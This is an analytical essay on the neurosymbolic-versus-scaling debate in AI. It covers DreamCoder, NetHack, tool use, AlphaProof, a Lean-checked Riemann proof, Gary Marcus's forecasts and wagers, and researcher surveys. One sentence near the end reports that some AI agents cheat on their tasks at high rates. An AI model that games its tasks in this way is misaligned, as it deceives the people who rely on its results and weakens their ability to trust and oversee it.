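It also outscored TbD, 98.8% to 91.9%, on larger scenes and longer questions than it had trained on. The test was easier than it sounds, because the part of each system that translates questions into programs had already trained on the full range of questions.

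The system needed so little data partly because Mao and colleagues had supplied much of the solution. They wrote the list of possible operations and the code for each, and used an object detector trained on 4,000 other pictures with the objects marked. The detector does not explain the whole advantage, since versions of the rival systems that also received separate objects still did worse. But the hand-written operations suited a world of simple shapes, and on real photographs the system only matched its rivals. *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (2025) extends the approach, but the approach has not produced a general-purpose competitor to large language models.

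### DreamCoder

A system that had to discover its own operations would be a better test of the programme. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, built one that learns by writing programs. It receives a few examples of a task, such as unsorted lists with their sorted versions, and searches for a program that reproduces them. It prefers the program with the highest value of

P(examples | program) × P(program | library)

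For a task like sorting, the first term is 1 if the program gets every example right and 0 otherwise. The second term is higher the shorter the program is when written with the functions in the system's library.

DreamCoder repeats a cycle of three phases. In the waking phase, it tries to solve a batch of tasks, using a neural network to choose which functions to try first. In the abstraction phase, it looks for code that its solutions share and adds it to the library as new functions. In the dreaming phase, it makes up tasks by running random programs from the library, solves them, and trains the network on those solutions and earlier ones. This provides plenty of training data even though the system typically starts with only 100 to 200 real tasks.

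A bigger library of functions makes programs shorter, and the network narrows the choice at each step. DreamCoder learned a function for finding the largest number in a list, then one for the nth largest, and then sorted a list with a program of five function calls. The same program takes 32 calls in the original functions. With ten functions to choose from at each step, there would be 10³² possible programs of that length. With five steps and a library of 30 functions, there would be about 24 million, and if the network could reduce the 30 to five likely ones, there would be 3,125.

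Before training, DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems within ten minutes each. After training on 128 others, it solved 79.6%. Under the looser computing limits of the contest that supplied the problems, it solved 84.3%, slightly more than the contest's best program. Starting from basic list operations and arithmetic, it also learned to express 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, building its own vector operations in the process.

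These results are impressive for so little data, but the data were tidy. For the physics tasks, DreamCoder received numbers that fitted each law, so it did not have to decide what to measure or which measurements to ignore. Ellis and colleagues acknowledged that their tasks had neat symbolic solutions, and that common sense and natural language would require "much more innovation". Learning from little data could still take a lot of computing. DreamCoder used about a year of processor time on 20 introductory exercises to rediscover the standard functions for working with lists from a very small starting set. Ellis and colleagues recommended giving future systems more built-in knowledge instead of having them learn everything from scratch.

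### The NetHack Challenge

The best-known direct contest between hand-written rules and neural networks was the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge, a competition to build a program that could win NetHack. In this text-based game from 1987, the player explores a dungeon of around 50 levels, fetches an amulet and escapes with it. The dungeon is different every time, death is permanent, and a winning game can take hundreds of thousands of moves. Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022) report in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* that 483 people registered. The organisers ranked entries by number of wins and then by median score, and ran every submission from a finalist through 4,096 games.

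No program won a game. Symbolic bots took the top three places, and the best had a median score nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural category. That neural entry, by the team RAPH, was itself a hybrid that used hand-written rules for exploring, eating and choosing what to do next, and a trained network only for fighting.

The winning bot, AutoAscend, consisted of hand-written strategies and conditions for switching between them. It stopped exploring when a monster appeared and stopped fighting when it needed emergency healing. It ate fresh corpses if they were safe, then food it had stored. If it was fainting from hunger, it prayed, but never within 500 turns of its last prayer. Even so, its median score was about 5,300, just above what players consider a beginner's score. The average winning human game scores nearly 7 million.

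Marcus called the result a "stunning upset" in Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), and suspected that symbolic systems won because a new dungeon cannot be memorised. Hambro and colleagues argued more specifically that programmers could easily turn what they knew about the game into strategies, while the networks had to discover strategies from rare rewards and work out which of many earlier moves had earned them. The bot's rule about prayer, for example, came from its programmers, and a network that learned only by playing would have had to starve or anger its god many times to learn it.

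The contest therefore showed that expert knowledge beat learning from scratch, at least with the amount of training the entrants could run. It could not show whether a network given that knowledge would play well, because nobody knew how best to supply it. Sutton's bitter lesson also predicts an early lead for hand-written knowledge, so the result alone was not evidence against it.

In *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) came closer to a fair test. They had AutoAscend play many games, recorded which strategy it was using at each point, and trained networks to imitate it. Their best network beat earlier purely neural ones by 127% when it learned only from recorded games, and by 25% when it could also practise. It still fell well short of AutoAscend, and they found that scaling alone would not close the gap. This is better evidence for the sceptics than the contest,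 though it concerns specialised networks rather than language models that have read about the game.

### How language models play NetHack

Large language models were trained on the strategy guides that the 2021 networks lacked, but they have not played NetHack well either. *BALROG* (2024) tests language models on a set of games, which it presents as tests of long-term planning and decision-making. In the NetHack Learning Environment, it scores progress from 0% for a new character to 100% for a win. The best score in its first tests was 1.57%, by o1-preview.

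*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) compares ways of controlling the character. GPT-5 reached 1.78% when it chose individual key presses and 4.64% when it could call skills written as code. The skills also cut the cost of a game from about $50 to $6. With skills, GPT-5 averaged about 1,300 points per game, well below AutoAscend's median of 5,300. An average is not directly comparable with a median, but AutoAscend, a hand-written bot from 2021, was probably still the better player.

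GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and newer models may do much better, as they have on ARC-AGI-3. *PRO-LONG* (2026) reports that models from 2026 improved at NetHack and ARC-AGI-3 when they could use code to search a complete log of their past moves. In these experiments, code helps general-purpose models act and remember, as supporters of hybrids would have expected.

### Language models that call tools

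By 2022 some developers were connecting language models to symbolic programs instead of trying to make the models do everything. In May of that year Ehud Karpas and colleagues at AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, described MRKL (pronounced "miracle"), which they called a neuro-symbolic architecture. It sends each request to a suitable module, such as a language model, a calculator or a database. For example, if a user asks what 4,237 times 5,487 is, the language model only has to pick out the numbers and the operation. The calculator returns 23,248,419, and the model puts the answer into words.

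Somebody still had to decide when to use each module. In 2023 Timo Schick and colleagues at Meta trained a model called Toolformer to learn this from ordinary text. They had a language model insert possible calls to a calculator, search engine and other tools into the text, and kept the calls whose results lowered the loss in predicting the following words. They then trained the model further on that text so that it would learn when to use each tool.

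Tool use has since become routine, and current agents write and run whole programs. This is good evidence for a modest version of Marcus's view, since a calculator does exact calculations more reliably and with less computation than a network does. But the model can use a calculator without having one built into it, just as a person can. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus claimed vindication for Apple's Tower of Hanoi study, which he had taken to show that language models are no substitute for good conventional algorithms. Yet the models Lawsen tested in his reply could write such an algorithm when asked.

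### AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from January 2024, gave the symbolic part a much larger role. A symbolic program applies the rules of geometry to a diagram until it can derive nothing new. If it has not reached the goal, a language model adds something to the diagram and the program tries again. In a proof that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, for example, the language model might add the midpoint of the third side. This splits the triangle into two matching halves, which lets the symbolic program finish the proof.

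AlphaGeometry, which combines a language model with a symbolic program, solved 25 of 30 problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads. The symbolic program solved 14 without the language model and 18 with human-designed hints. The language model was trained on about 100 million examples generated by the symbolic program. Both parts therefore contributed a great deal, and AlphaGeometry is one of the clearest successes of the neurosymbolic approach.

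AlphaProof, which followed in July 2024, searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language for mathematics. Lean checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, so the system could practise on millions of problems and learn from the proofs that passed. Together with a new version of AlphaGeometry, AlphaProof solved four of the six problems at that year's Olympiad. People first translated the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them. Marcus (2024), in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, presented the two systems as a sign of where AI was going.

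The separate symbolic system soon became unnecessary for Olympiad problems. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reached gold-medal level with a reasoning model that wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the time limit for human contestants and without a proof checker such as Lean. Training on problems with checkable answers had still helped produce such models.

### The Riemann hypothesis

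Lean became central to the argument again on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies precise limits on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from a simple estimate. The proof also covers a more general version of the hypothesis. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, and written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

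The next day the groups that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof. They confirmed that it proved the hypothesis as Mathlib already stated it, so nobody had made the problem easier by changing a definition. They also ran the proof through several independently written checkers, in case it relied on a bug in Lean.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that the AI could not have done it without Alpöge, who had guided the work for months. He also stressed its dependence on Lean and on Mathlib, which contains over two million lines that people had built up over years. Fields such as medicine have nothing comparable, so he doubted that the success would carry over to them.

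Alpöge's account supports the first point only in part. In a letter quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler setting and guided Claude to the right version of the full problem. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The letter also describes new ideas in the proof, whereas Marcus wrote that he had heard of no new techniques.

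Other recent results needed much less guidance. Torres summarises a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's months of work with the 377 mathematical results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Those results show that models can produce new mathematics without an expert directing each step, though not that a model could have proved the Riemann hypothesis alone.

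Marcus has a stronger case about Lean, although he describes it as a system for solving problems and it was used here mainly to check the proof. No person could have checked 250,000 pages in a reasonable time, so without Lean almost nobody would have had grounds to believe the result. It is less clear how much Lean helped Claude find the argument. For an earlier, smaller result about the function at the centre of the hypothesis, Anthropic had two mathematicians examine Claude's findings while Claude and another employee produced the Lean version, so Claude had evidently found that result before the formal proof was finished.

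Marcus compares the proof to the chess victory of IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, which led to little outside chess. The comparison seems too harsh, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and answers medical questions. Marcus argues more convincingly that few activities can be checked as strictly as a proof. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, accepts that the methods depend on being able to test the results, but thinks improvements to AI itself can be tested. If he is right, success could spread quickly to some very important fields, even if contract negotiation takes longer.

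### Symbols beside the model or inside it

Evidence since 2020 strongly supports the claim that symbolic tools help. Language models play NetHack better with coded skills, multiply more reliably with a calculator and can use Lean to prove theorems whose proofs are too long for people to check. Marcus was right to resist the idea that AI should do without such tools. But many supporters of scaling never held that idea, and giving a model access to Python does not require accepting Marcus's account of intelligence.

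The claim that engineers must build symbolic structure into the model has fared much worse. Marcus wrote in 2020 that systems without detailed, structured internal models of the world would "forever resemble GPT-2". Nobody designed such models into the transformers behind today's reasoning systems. Yet these systems learned to solve Olympiad problems in ordinary language, and GPT-6 Astra learned to invent an algebraic shorthand for the rules of unfamiliar games. Bengio's bet that deep learning could achieve something like symbolic computation by other means now looks better.

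Marcus can still reply that these networks may have learned to manipulate symbols internally, as he allowed in 2020. Researchers would have to look inside them to find out, as they did with Othello-GPT. If they found variables and operations there, that would support his theory of what reasoning requires, but it would also show that training can produce them without engineers building them in.

*Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) makes a different case for built-in structure, arguing that if engineers can extract symbolic descriptions from a network, they can ask what it would do in other circumstances, correct it and sometimes guarantee that it behaves correctly or fairly. Tools outside the model do not provide this. For example, Lean can guarantee that a proof Claude has written is valid, but not what Claude will do next.

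## Forecasts and wagers: the claim that deep learning was hitting a wall

Marcus published the sceptics' best-known forecast on 10 March 2022, in a Nautilus essay titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He was more cautious in the text, writing that researchers "may already be running into scaling limits" and were "perhaps" close to diminishing returns.

### What Marcus argued in 2022

In their work on scaling laws, Kaplan and colleagues had shown that larger models predict the next word better. Marcus first objected that predicting words is not the deep comprehension that true AI would need. This was fair, but comprehension could still improve along with prediction, so the objection was a reason to test larger models and gave little indication of how well they would do.

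He also pointed out that scaling laws are observations, unlike the law of gravity, and might stop holding. He compared them to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years, which had arguably begun to slow a decade earlier. Kaplan and colleagues agreed that their curve would have to level off eventually. But Moore's law also supports the other side, because it held for decades without any guarantee, and companies that relied on it did very well.

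As evidence that limits were already near, Marcus said that models larger than GPT-3 had begun to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He cited DeepMind's uneven results for Gopher and Google's paper on its chatbot LaMDA, which he summarised as finding that larger models were more fluent but no more trustworthy. Google put it more mildly, saying that size improved safety and factual accuracy less than it improved the quality of conversation. Google also reported large gains from fine-tuning the model on people's judgements and letting it look things up. These papers were good evidence against relying on size alone, but much weaker evidence that deep learning itself was hitting a wall, as Marcus's title claimed.

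Marcus's argument about high-stakes uses did not depend on whether progress was slowing. He wrote that deep learning is best when "rough-ready results" are enough, as when a phone searches for a photo of a rabbit. In driving or medicine, a single error can kill, and errors tend to come in situations unlike the training data. He gave the example of a Tesla in "Full Self Driving" mode that met a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of the road. The car recognised neither the person nor the sign, and the driver had to take over.

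Marcus proposed combining neural networks with symbolic methods, and used spell-checkers as an example. Programmers once wrote rules about likely typing errors. Google could instead learn from its records of how users corrected themselves, which works better for common mistakes. But Davis had noticed that Google also corrects "cleopxjqco" to "Cleopatra", though probably nobody had typed that before. Marcus therefore thought a good spell-checker needs both methods. His general advice looks good in 2026, mostly because language models now use symbolic tools.

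### The reception and the next models

Altman mocked the essay a month after it appeared, when OpenAI released DALL-E 2. Two years after publishing it, Marcus wrote a report card, *deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, in which he recalled that hundreds of people on Twitter had loved the essay and thousands had hated it. He suspected that most had read only its title.

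The essay was badly timed in what it said about reasoning. Less than four months later, Minerva greatly improved on earlier models' results on the MATH benchmark. ChatGPT followed in November and GPT-4 the next March. Minerva's improvement did not depend on size alone, but it was hard to reconcile with the claim that deep learning was hitting a wall.

In the report card, Marcus reviewed about twenty statements from the essay and marked nearly all of them "still true" or still open. Many of them show very little about whether progress has slowed, because they could hardly have failed. A claim that models make stupid errors, or that scaling has not solved the problem of misinformation, stays true until almost the last error disappears. Marcus did accept that scaling had "undeniably helped", and he would have softened the title slightly to make clear that progress in some directions does not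 mean progress in all.

The idea of diminishing returns became more popular in late 2024. In an interview with Hoffmann, *‘Not on the Best Path’*, Marcus said that everyone had dismissed him when he used the phrase in 2022, but that companies were now getting less than they expected from their largest training runs. The following February, *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025), published in *Fortune*, argued that pure scaling had failed to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI) after about half a trillion dollars of investment. That August, Altman admitted that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the release of GPT-5, and Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘It’s almost tragic’*, said the backlash validated what Marcus had said for years.

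Increasing model size had always brought diminishing returns, at least when measured by loss. Marcus was right that developers would need something besides larger text predictors, and they found it in reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. But these are deep learning too, and the models that came after GPT-5 improved quickly on mathematics, programming and unfamiliar games. The forecast in the text of his article was therefore much more accurate than its title's claim that deep learning was hitting a wall.

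### Radiologists, driverless cars and other optimistic forecasts

Optimists had made worse forecasts. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said that people should "stop training radiologists now" because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years. Marcus wrote in 2022 that no radiologist had lost their job to deep learning, and repeated this in 2024. Hospitals still train and employ radiologists in 2026, many of whom use AI to help read scans.

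Hinton had combined a forecast about a task with advice about a profession. Even a network that reads scans as well as a doctor does not replace the doctor, who must also consider the patient's history. Marcus noted that the systems of 2022 worked mostly or entirely from images and sometimes mistook dirt on an image for a finding. Hinton's forecast about scans was specific enough to be proved wrong, but his November 2020 prediction that deep learning would "be able to do everything" can't be checked because he gave no date.

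Altman's prediction has held up better. In the essay, Marcus doubted Altman's claim that computers would be able to read legal documents and give medical advice within a few years. In 2024 Marcus still saw no reliable version of either. Language models now routinely do both, so Altman was right about their abilities, though people still disagree about how far to trust the results.

Both sides made mistakes about driverless cars. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, said in 2015 that true self-driving was two years away and repeated much the same forecast every year. In May 2022, Marcus guaranteed that Musk would not ship "level 5" cars, which can drive anywhere a person can, that year or the next, and he was right. But in March 2024, Marcus wrote that there was "still no commercial rollout" of autonomous driving. By then Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had been selling driverless rides in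 Phoenix for more than three years and was also selling them in San Francisco.

Waymo has since expanded to more American cities, but its cars stay within areas the company has chosen and mapped. They therefore fall short of level 5, and the careful mapping makes Waymo a poor example of what scale alone can do. Marcus's expectations have changed too. One of his forecasts on Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, a page where people bet on them, is that driverless taxis will be common by 2029 but available in fewer than half of the world's major cities.

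Musk also predicted that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. In *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, Marcus described a bet that he and the investor Damion Hankejh offered against this prediction. To win, they would need only one piece of intellectual work that the best humans could do and the AI could not. The leading models' first scores on ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026, were very low, which suggests that Marcus and Hankejh would have won easily.

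### The tests offered to Musk and Brundage

Marcus first challenged Musk on 31 May 2022, the day after Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, he offered to bet $100,000 that AI would not manage three of five tasks in 2029. He had drawn up the tasks with Davis, and he later added that a single system must do all three. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) reported in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* that other people had raised the stake to half a million dollars within days. Musk had not replied a week after the first letter, and the offer never became a wager.

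Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI in October 2024, agreed to bet against Marcus. They set out ten tasks that December in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (Marcus and Brundage). If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Brundage wins and Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. A panel of judges will decide whether each task is feasible at a modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. The judges can allow some tailoring to each task, but not ten completely separate systems.

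The judges do not have to rule until the wager ends, so the last column is a provisional reading of the public evidence.

| Task | Offered to Musk | In the Brundage wager | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters | Yes | Yes | Undecided |
| Answer searching questions about a new novel | Yes | Yes | Probably met |
| Turn published proofs into a form a computer can check | Yes | Yes | Probably met |
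| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Yes | Yes | Undecided |
| Cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen | Yes | No | Unmet |
| Master almost any new video game within hours | No | Yes | Undecided |
| Write newspaper-quality obituaries without invented facts | No | Yes | Undecided |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | No | Yes | Undecided |
| Write Pulitzer-level books almost unaided | No | Yes | Unmet |
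| Write Oscar-level screenplays almost unaided | No | Yes | Unmet |
| Make Nobel-level discoveries almost unaided | No | Yes | Undecided |

The task involving a novel suits language models because they can take in a whole book at once. The best evidence on proofs is the Riemann result. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, estimates that the proof's Lean code is probably longer than all the Lean code people have ever written. Torres cites a number theorist's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, so the work must have involved translating a great deal of existing mathematics into Lean. The wager is still stricter in one respect, because the AI has to translate all of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

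A Lean proof is a poor guide to whether AI can do the programming task, even though it is also a very long piece of code without errors. Ordinary software has no check as strict as Lean's, and a non-expert's description may leave out what the program should do in unusual cases. The games task is also undecided. GPT-6 Astra mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games in one setup, but most commercial games are much larger and more complex.

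The discovery task may be the hardest to settle. The Riemann hypothesis is surely important enough, but Alpöge guided the work for months, and the wager allows little or no human involvement. OpenAI's October results needed much less guidance, but the judges would have to decide whether any of them was "paradigm-shifting". The kitchen task is the clearest failure, as LeCun's October remarks about robots and household chores suggest.

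If these readings are right, AI needs to do only one of the two undecided tasks on Musk's list to reach three out of five, and it has three years left. Brundage is in a much weaker position. He can lose only two tasks, so if AI cannot write the books or the screenplays, it must do all the other eight within 13 months.

Brundage also accepted poor odds. Risking $20,000 to win $2,000 makes sense only for someone at least 91% sure of winning. In early 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. The same forecasters gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of Marcus's proposed tasks before 2030. They evidently expected rapid progress but thought Brundage had set the bar too high, and it now seems that he had.

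### Pinker and Aaronson

In June 2022 Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had a broader argument, which Aaronson published on his blog as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022). Pinker separated the scientific question of whether people use language the way GPT-3 does from the engineering question of whether scaling is the way to build better AI. He thought the answer to the first was clearly no. GPT-3 had trained on about half a trillion words, which he put at 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children become fairly fluent in three years. Later progress in AI does not affect this argument, because a machine can match a human ability by working differently.

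Pinker rejected general intelligence as an engineering goal. He defined intelligence as using information to attain a goal in an environment, and concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, so a good driver need not be a good babysitter. He therefore expected "just better and better gadgets", not general intelligence. He also thought GPT-3's lack of any representation of intentions explained why nobody used it to answer email or write legal briefs, except as a demonstration.

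Aaronson admitted that he could not define general intelligence, but offered an example he thought anyone would accept: a program that says whatever Einstein would say but thinks a thousand times faster. Pinker answered that speed helps little when the number of possible theories grows exponentially. If each extra yes-or-no choice doubles the number of theories, a thousandfold speed-up covers only about ten more choices. Experiments would also take just as long as before. Aaronson replied that his imaginary Einstein already had the real one's talent for finding short cuts through the possible theories, and the speed-up came on top of that. His reply answers the objection about the number of theories but not the one about experiments.

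They differed most usefully over what would count as evidence. Aaronson predicted that by the end of the decade people would know far more about whether larger, modified language models could reject absurd premises, avoid contradicting themselves and produce original proofs. He also said, in a comment reprinted in New Savanna's *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022), that he had "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution".

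The original proofs arrived about three years before the deadline. The timing surprised even people who followed the field closely. Aaronson recalls that at a dinner on 19 November 2026 someone asked whether AI was still several years from proving the Riemann hypothesis. He advised against being sure of that, and learned of the proof the next morning. Pinker's remark about email and legal briefs now looks wrong, since people use language models for both. His view of intelligence as a collection of separate skills is harder to test, but it fits awkwardly with models that use the same network to write software, prove theorems and learn games.

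### From capability to reliability and profit

Marcus began to shift his argument in August 2023 with *What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?* He noted that investors were counting on trillion-dollar markets while rumoured revenues were in the hundreds of millions. In May 2025, The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* summarised his view that the technology was too flawed to be transformative.

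Later that year Marcus connected the technical and financial arguments. He wrote that language models cannot be reliable because they lack proper models of the world, and that without reliability their profits are limited. He expected the AI boom to collapse in 2026.

By September 2026, Marcus had conceded a good deal on capability. He called GPT-6 Astra impressive and said it seemed to be a "genuine advance", though he expected it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. After the Riemann proof, he still argued that AI was not trustworthy enough for many uses, and added that it was not profitable enough to justify the investment. Some agents cheat on their tasks at high rates, which supports his point about trust.

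His financial case is strongest in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), from 13 November. He had warned in 2023 that companies using similar methods and data would not be able to keep a technical lead, and that price wars would follow. He now cited a reported cost of $10 billion to develop the Claude 5.5 models, and said neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had ever been demonstrably profitable, apart from one quarter at Anthropic that he attributed to subsidies. Nvidia's shares had fallen 29% in six months, and shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, had fallen 54%. He admitted that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected.

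Three days later, in *Game over, man* (Marcus, 2026), he wrote that the bubble seemed to have popped. Market prices have not shown whether he was right. Marcus had said Anthropic would be lucky to be worth $1.5 trillion when it went public, but it finished its first day of trading on 19 November at about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. Its shares fell below the offer price within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45% above it, according to *Fortune*.

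Even a collapse in share prices would be weak evidence for Marcus's 2022 claim that deep learning was hitting a wall. Profits can be low because a product is unreliable, or because several companies sell equally good products and undercut one another, as he predicted in 2023. In the second case customers benefit, and the models can keep improving as long as someone pays to train them. Manifold's list has separate forecasts about profits and capability. One is that profit margins on language models will be slim in 2029. Another, which bad financial results cannot confirm, is that human experts will still far outclass AI in plenty of jobs.

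## What researchers said when surveyed

In mid-2022 most researchers who worked on language doubted that scaling would be enough, but they thought their colleagues were about evenly divided. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey, conducted that May and June, of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Its lead author, Julian Michael, had replied to the octopus argument in 2020, and Samuel Bowman was also on the team.

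### A strong statement about scale

Michael and colleagues asked people whether they agreed or disagreed, strongly or weakly, with 32 statements. People could not choose a neutral answer, but they could say that a statement made no sense or that they knew too little to judge. They then guessed what share of respondents would agree, choosing from five bands such as 40–60%.

The statement about scaling was strongly worded. It said that larger versions of "established existing techniques", using whatever computing power and data might become available before the century ends, would be enough to solve "any important real-world problem or application in NLP" for practical purposes. Only 17% of respondents agreed or weakly agreed, while their average guess was that 47% would. This was the largest gap between guess and result for any statement in the survey.

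| Statement, in brief | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling existing techniques can solve any important problem | 17% | 47% |
| Some problems will require explicit linguistic structure | 50% | 12–19 points too low |
| Some problems will require strong assumptions designed by experts | 51% | 12–19 points too low |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |
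| The field should draw more on sciences such as cognitive science | 82% | 53% |
| Some model trained only on text could understand language | 51% | 49% |

The 17% figure depends heavily on the word "any", because someone who expected larger models to solve every important problem except one should have disagreed. "Established existing techniques" is also ambiguous. It could mean only text prediction, which would make the statement the more-of-the-same claim, or it could include reinforcement learning, which was decades old by 2022, so a person who foresaw today's reasoning models could have answered either way.

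At least about a third of respondents doubted both the statement and the symbolic alternative, since 83% disagreed with the statement and only 50% thought linguistic structure would be necessary. Many apparently expected progress to come from elsewhere. When Michael and colleagues asked where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from, the most popular answer, with 33%, was new ways of formulating problems and designing tasks. Respondents had expected the most popular answer to be hardware and data scaling.

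Still, 57% of respondents agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps towards AGI, a term that Michael and colleagues deliberately left undefined. So at least 40% must have thought that the models were a real advance but that scaling existing techniques would not be enough.

Opinions did not divide neatly into two camps. People who worried about too much focus on scale also tended to think that private firms had too much influence, but the correlation was only 0.43 (1 would be perfect). The main pattern in the answers, which Michael and colleagues labelled "scaling maximalism", accounted for 11.7% of the variation.

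### Who answered

The survey drew 480 complete responses. Michael and colleagues based their results on the 327 respondents who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. They counted 6,323 researchers who met that standard, so about 5% of them took part.

Those 327 were not a random sample. If they had been, the margin of error on the 17% would have been about four points either way. Of the respondents, 58% were in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional society. Only 3% were in China, compared with 9% of members. Academics made up 73% of respondents, and 37% had heard about the survey through Twitter, which Michael and colleagues considered one of the most likely sources of bias.

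These biases may have shifted the 17% figure in different directions. Having too many Americans in the sample could have raised it, because Americans were about twice as likely as Europeans to think that a text-only model could understand language (61% against 31%), and people who thought so were more likely to believe in scaling. The excess of academics may have lowered it, since 82% of them thought private firms had too much influence, compared with 58% of respondents in industry.

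### A majority that thought it was a minority

As Michael and colleagues mention, part of the gap between 17% and 47% may arise because people who don't know what others think tend to guess near the middle, which makes unpopular opinions look more popular than they are. This cannot explain the guesses about linguistic structure and expert-designed assumptions, because about half of respondents agreed with those statements and the average guesses were well below that. Respondents consistently overestimated how far their colleagues had accepted Sutton's bitter lesson.

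An unrepresentative sample could also have created a gap if people were guessing about the whole field. But 47% would be right for the field only if nearly half of the researchers who did not take part agreed with the scaling statement, which seems unlikely given that 17% of participants did.

Most language researchers were therefore probably resistant to the strong form of the hypothesis, though they did not know they were in the majority. This fits Branwen's complaint, made that May, that scaling was a minority view. The hostile reaction to Marcus's Nautilus essay may also have been unrepresentative, because two months later most of the researchers surveyed shared at least his doubt that scaling would be enough.

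The mistake may have arisen partly because believers in scaling were unusually visible. Most respondents (82%) expected industry to produce the most-cited papers of the next decade, and anyone who followed the field through those papers could easily mistake the companies' confidence for general opinion. Michael and colleagues point out that researchers who misjudge their peers' opinions may spend time defending a view as provocative when most of their readers already hold it, or avoid a topic because they wrongly think nobody else values it.

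### The AAAI survey of 2025

For a March 2025 report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional society for the whole field, surveyed 475 people, about a fifth of them students (AAAI, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that more than three-quarters of respondents thought "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI.

| | NLP survey, 2022 | AAAI survey, 2025 |
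|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 327 recent authors in language research | People from across AI |
| Share in academia | 73% | 67% |
| Location | 58% in the United States | 53% in North America |
| What would be scaled | "Established existing techniques" | "Current approaches" |
| Goal | Solving any important problem in NLP | AGI |
| Sceptical answers | 83% | 76% |

The two surveys had different respondents and covered different goals, so the fall from 83% to 76% does not show that researchers were becoming more favorable to scaling. "Current approaches" had also changed meaning by 2025. AAAI's panel worked on the study between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when the first reasoning models appeared, so scaling current approaches could include a great deal of reinforcement learning.

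Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described the 76% as doubting that scaling large language models would achieve AGI. The survey question was broader, so the respondents were rejecting more than the article said. But "dead end" overstates their view, because a method that cannot reach a goal alone may still help to reach it, as most language researchers thought in 2022.

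AAAI also let people choose which topics to answer questions about, so the 76% is probably not a share of all 475. Only 36%, or about 170 people, answered the questions for a report chapter chaired by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, *AI Perception vs. Reality*. *AI Perception vs. Reality* warns that these respondents selected themselves. Of them, 79% thought the current perception of AI's abilities did not match reality.

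Slightly more than 55% of respondents chose the questions on reasoning. AAAI asked them for the minimum percentage of symbolic techniques that human-level reasoning would require, and 61.8% answered half or more. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* summarised the result as a call for a heavy dose of an older kind of AI. It is hard to know what half would mean in practice, because a language model that uses a proof checker might count as mostly neural or mostly symbolic, depending on whether one counts components, computing power or ideas. The same group defined reasoning loosely, since only 23.7% said it had to involve a formal system and solver.

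### How much weight a majority deserves

Surveys like these are good evidence of what researchers believed, and therefore of which projects they were likely to pursue or recommend for publication, but much weaker evidence of what larger models would do. Michael and colleagues wrote that a majority vote could not resolve the issues. They also suspected that some people answered partly to show which side they were on or where they stood relative to received opinion.

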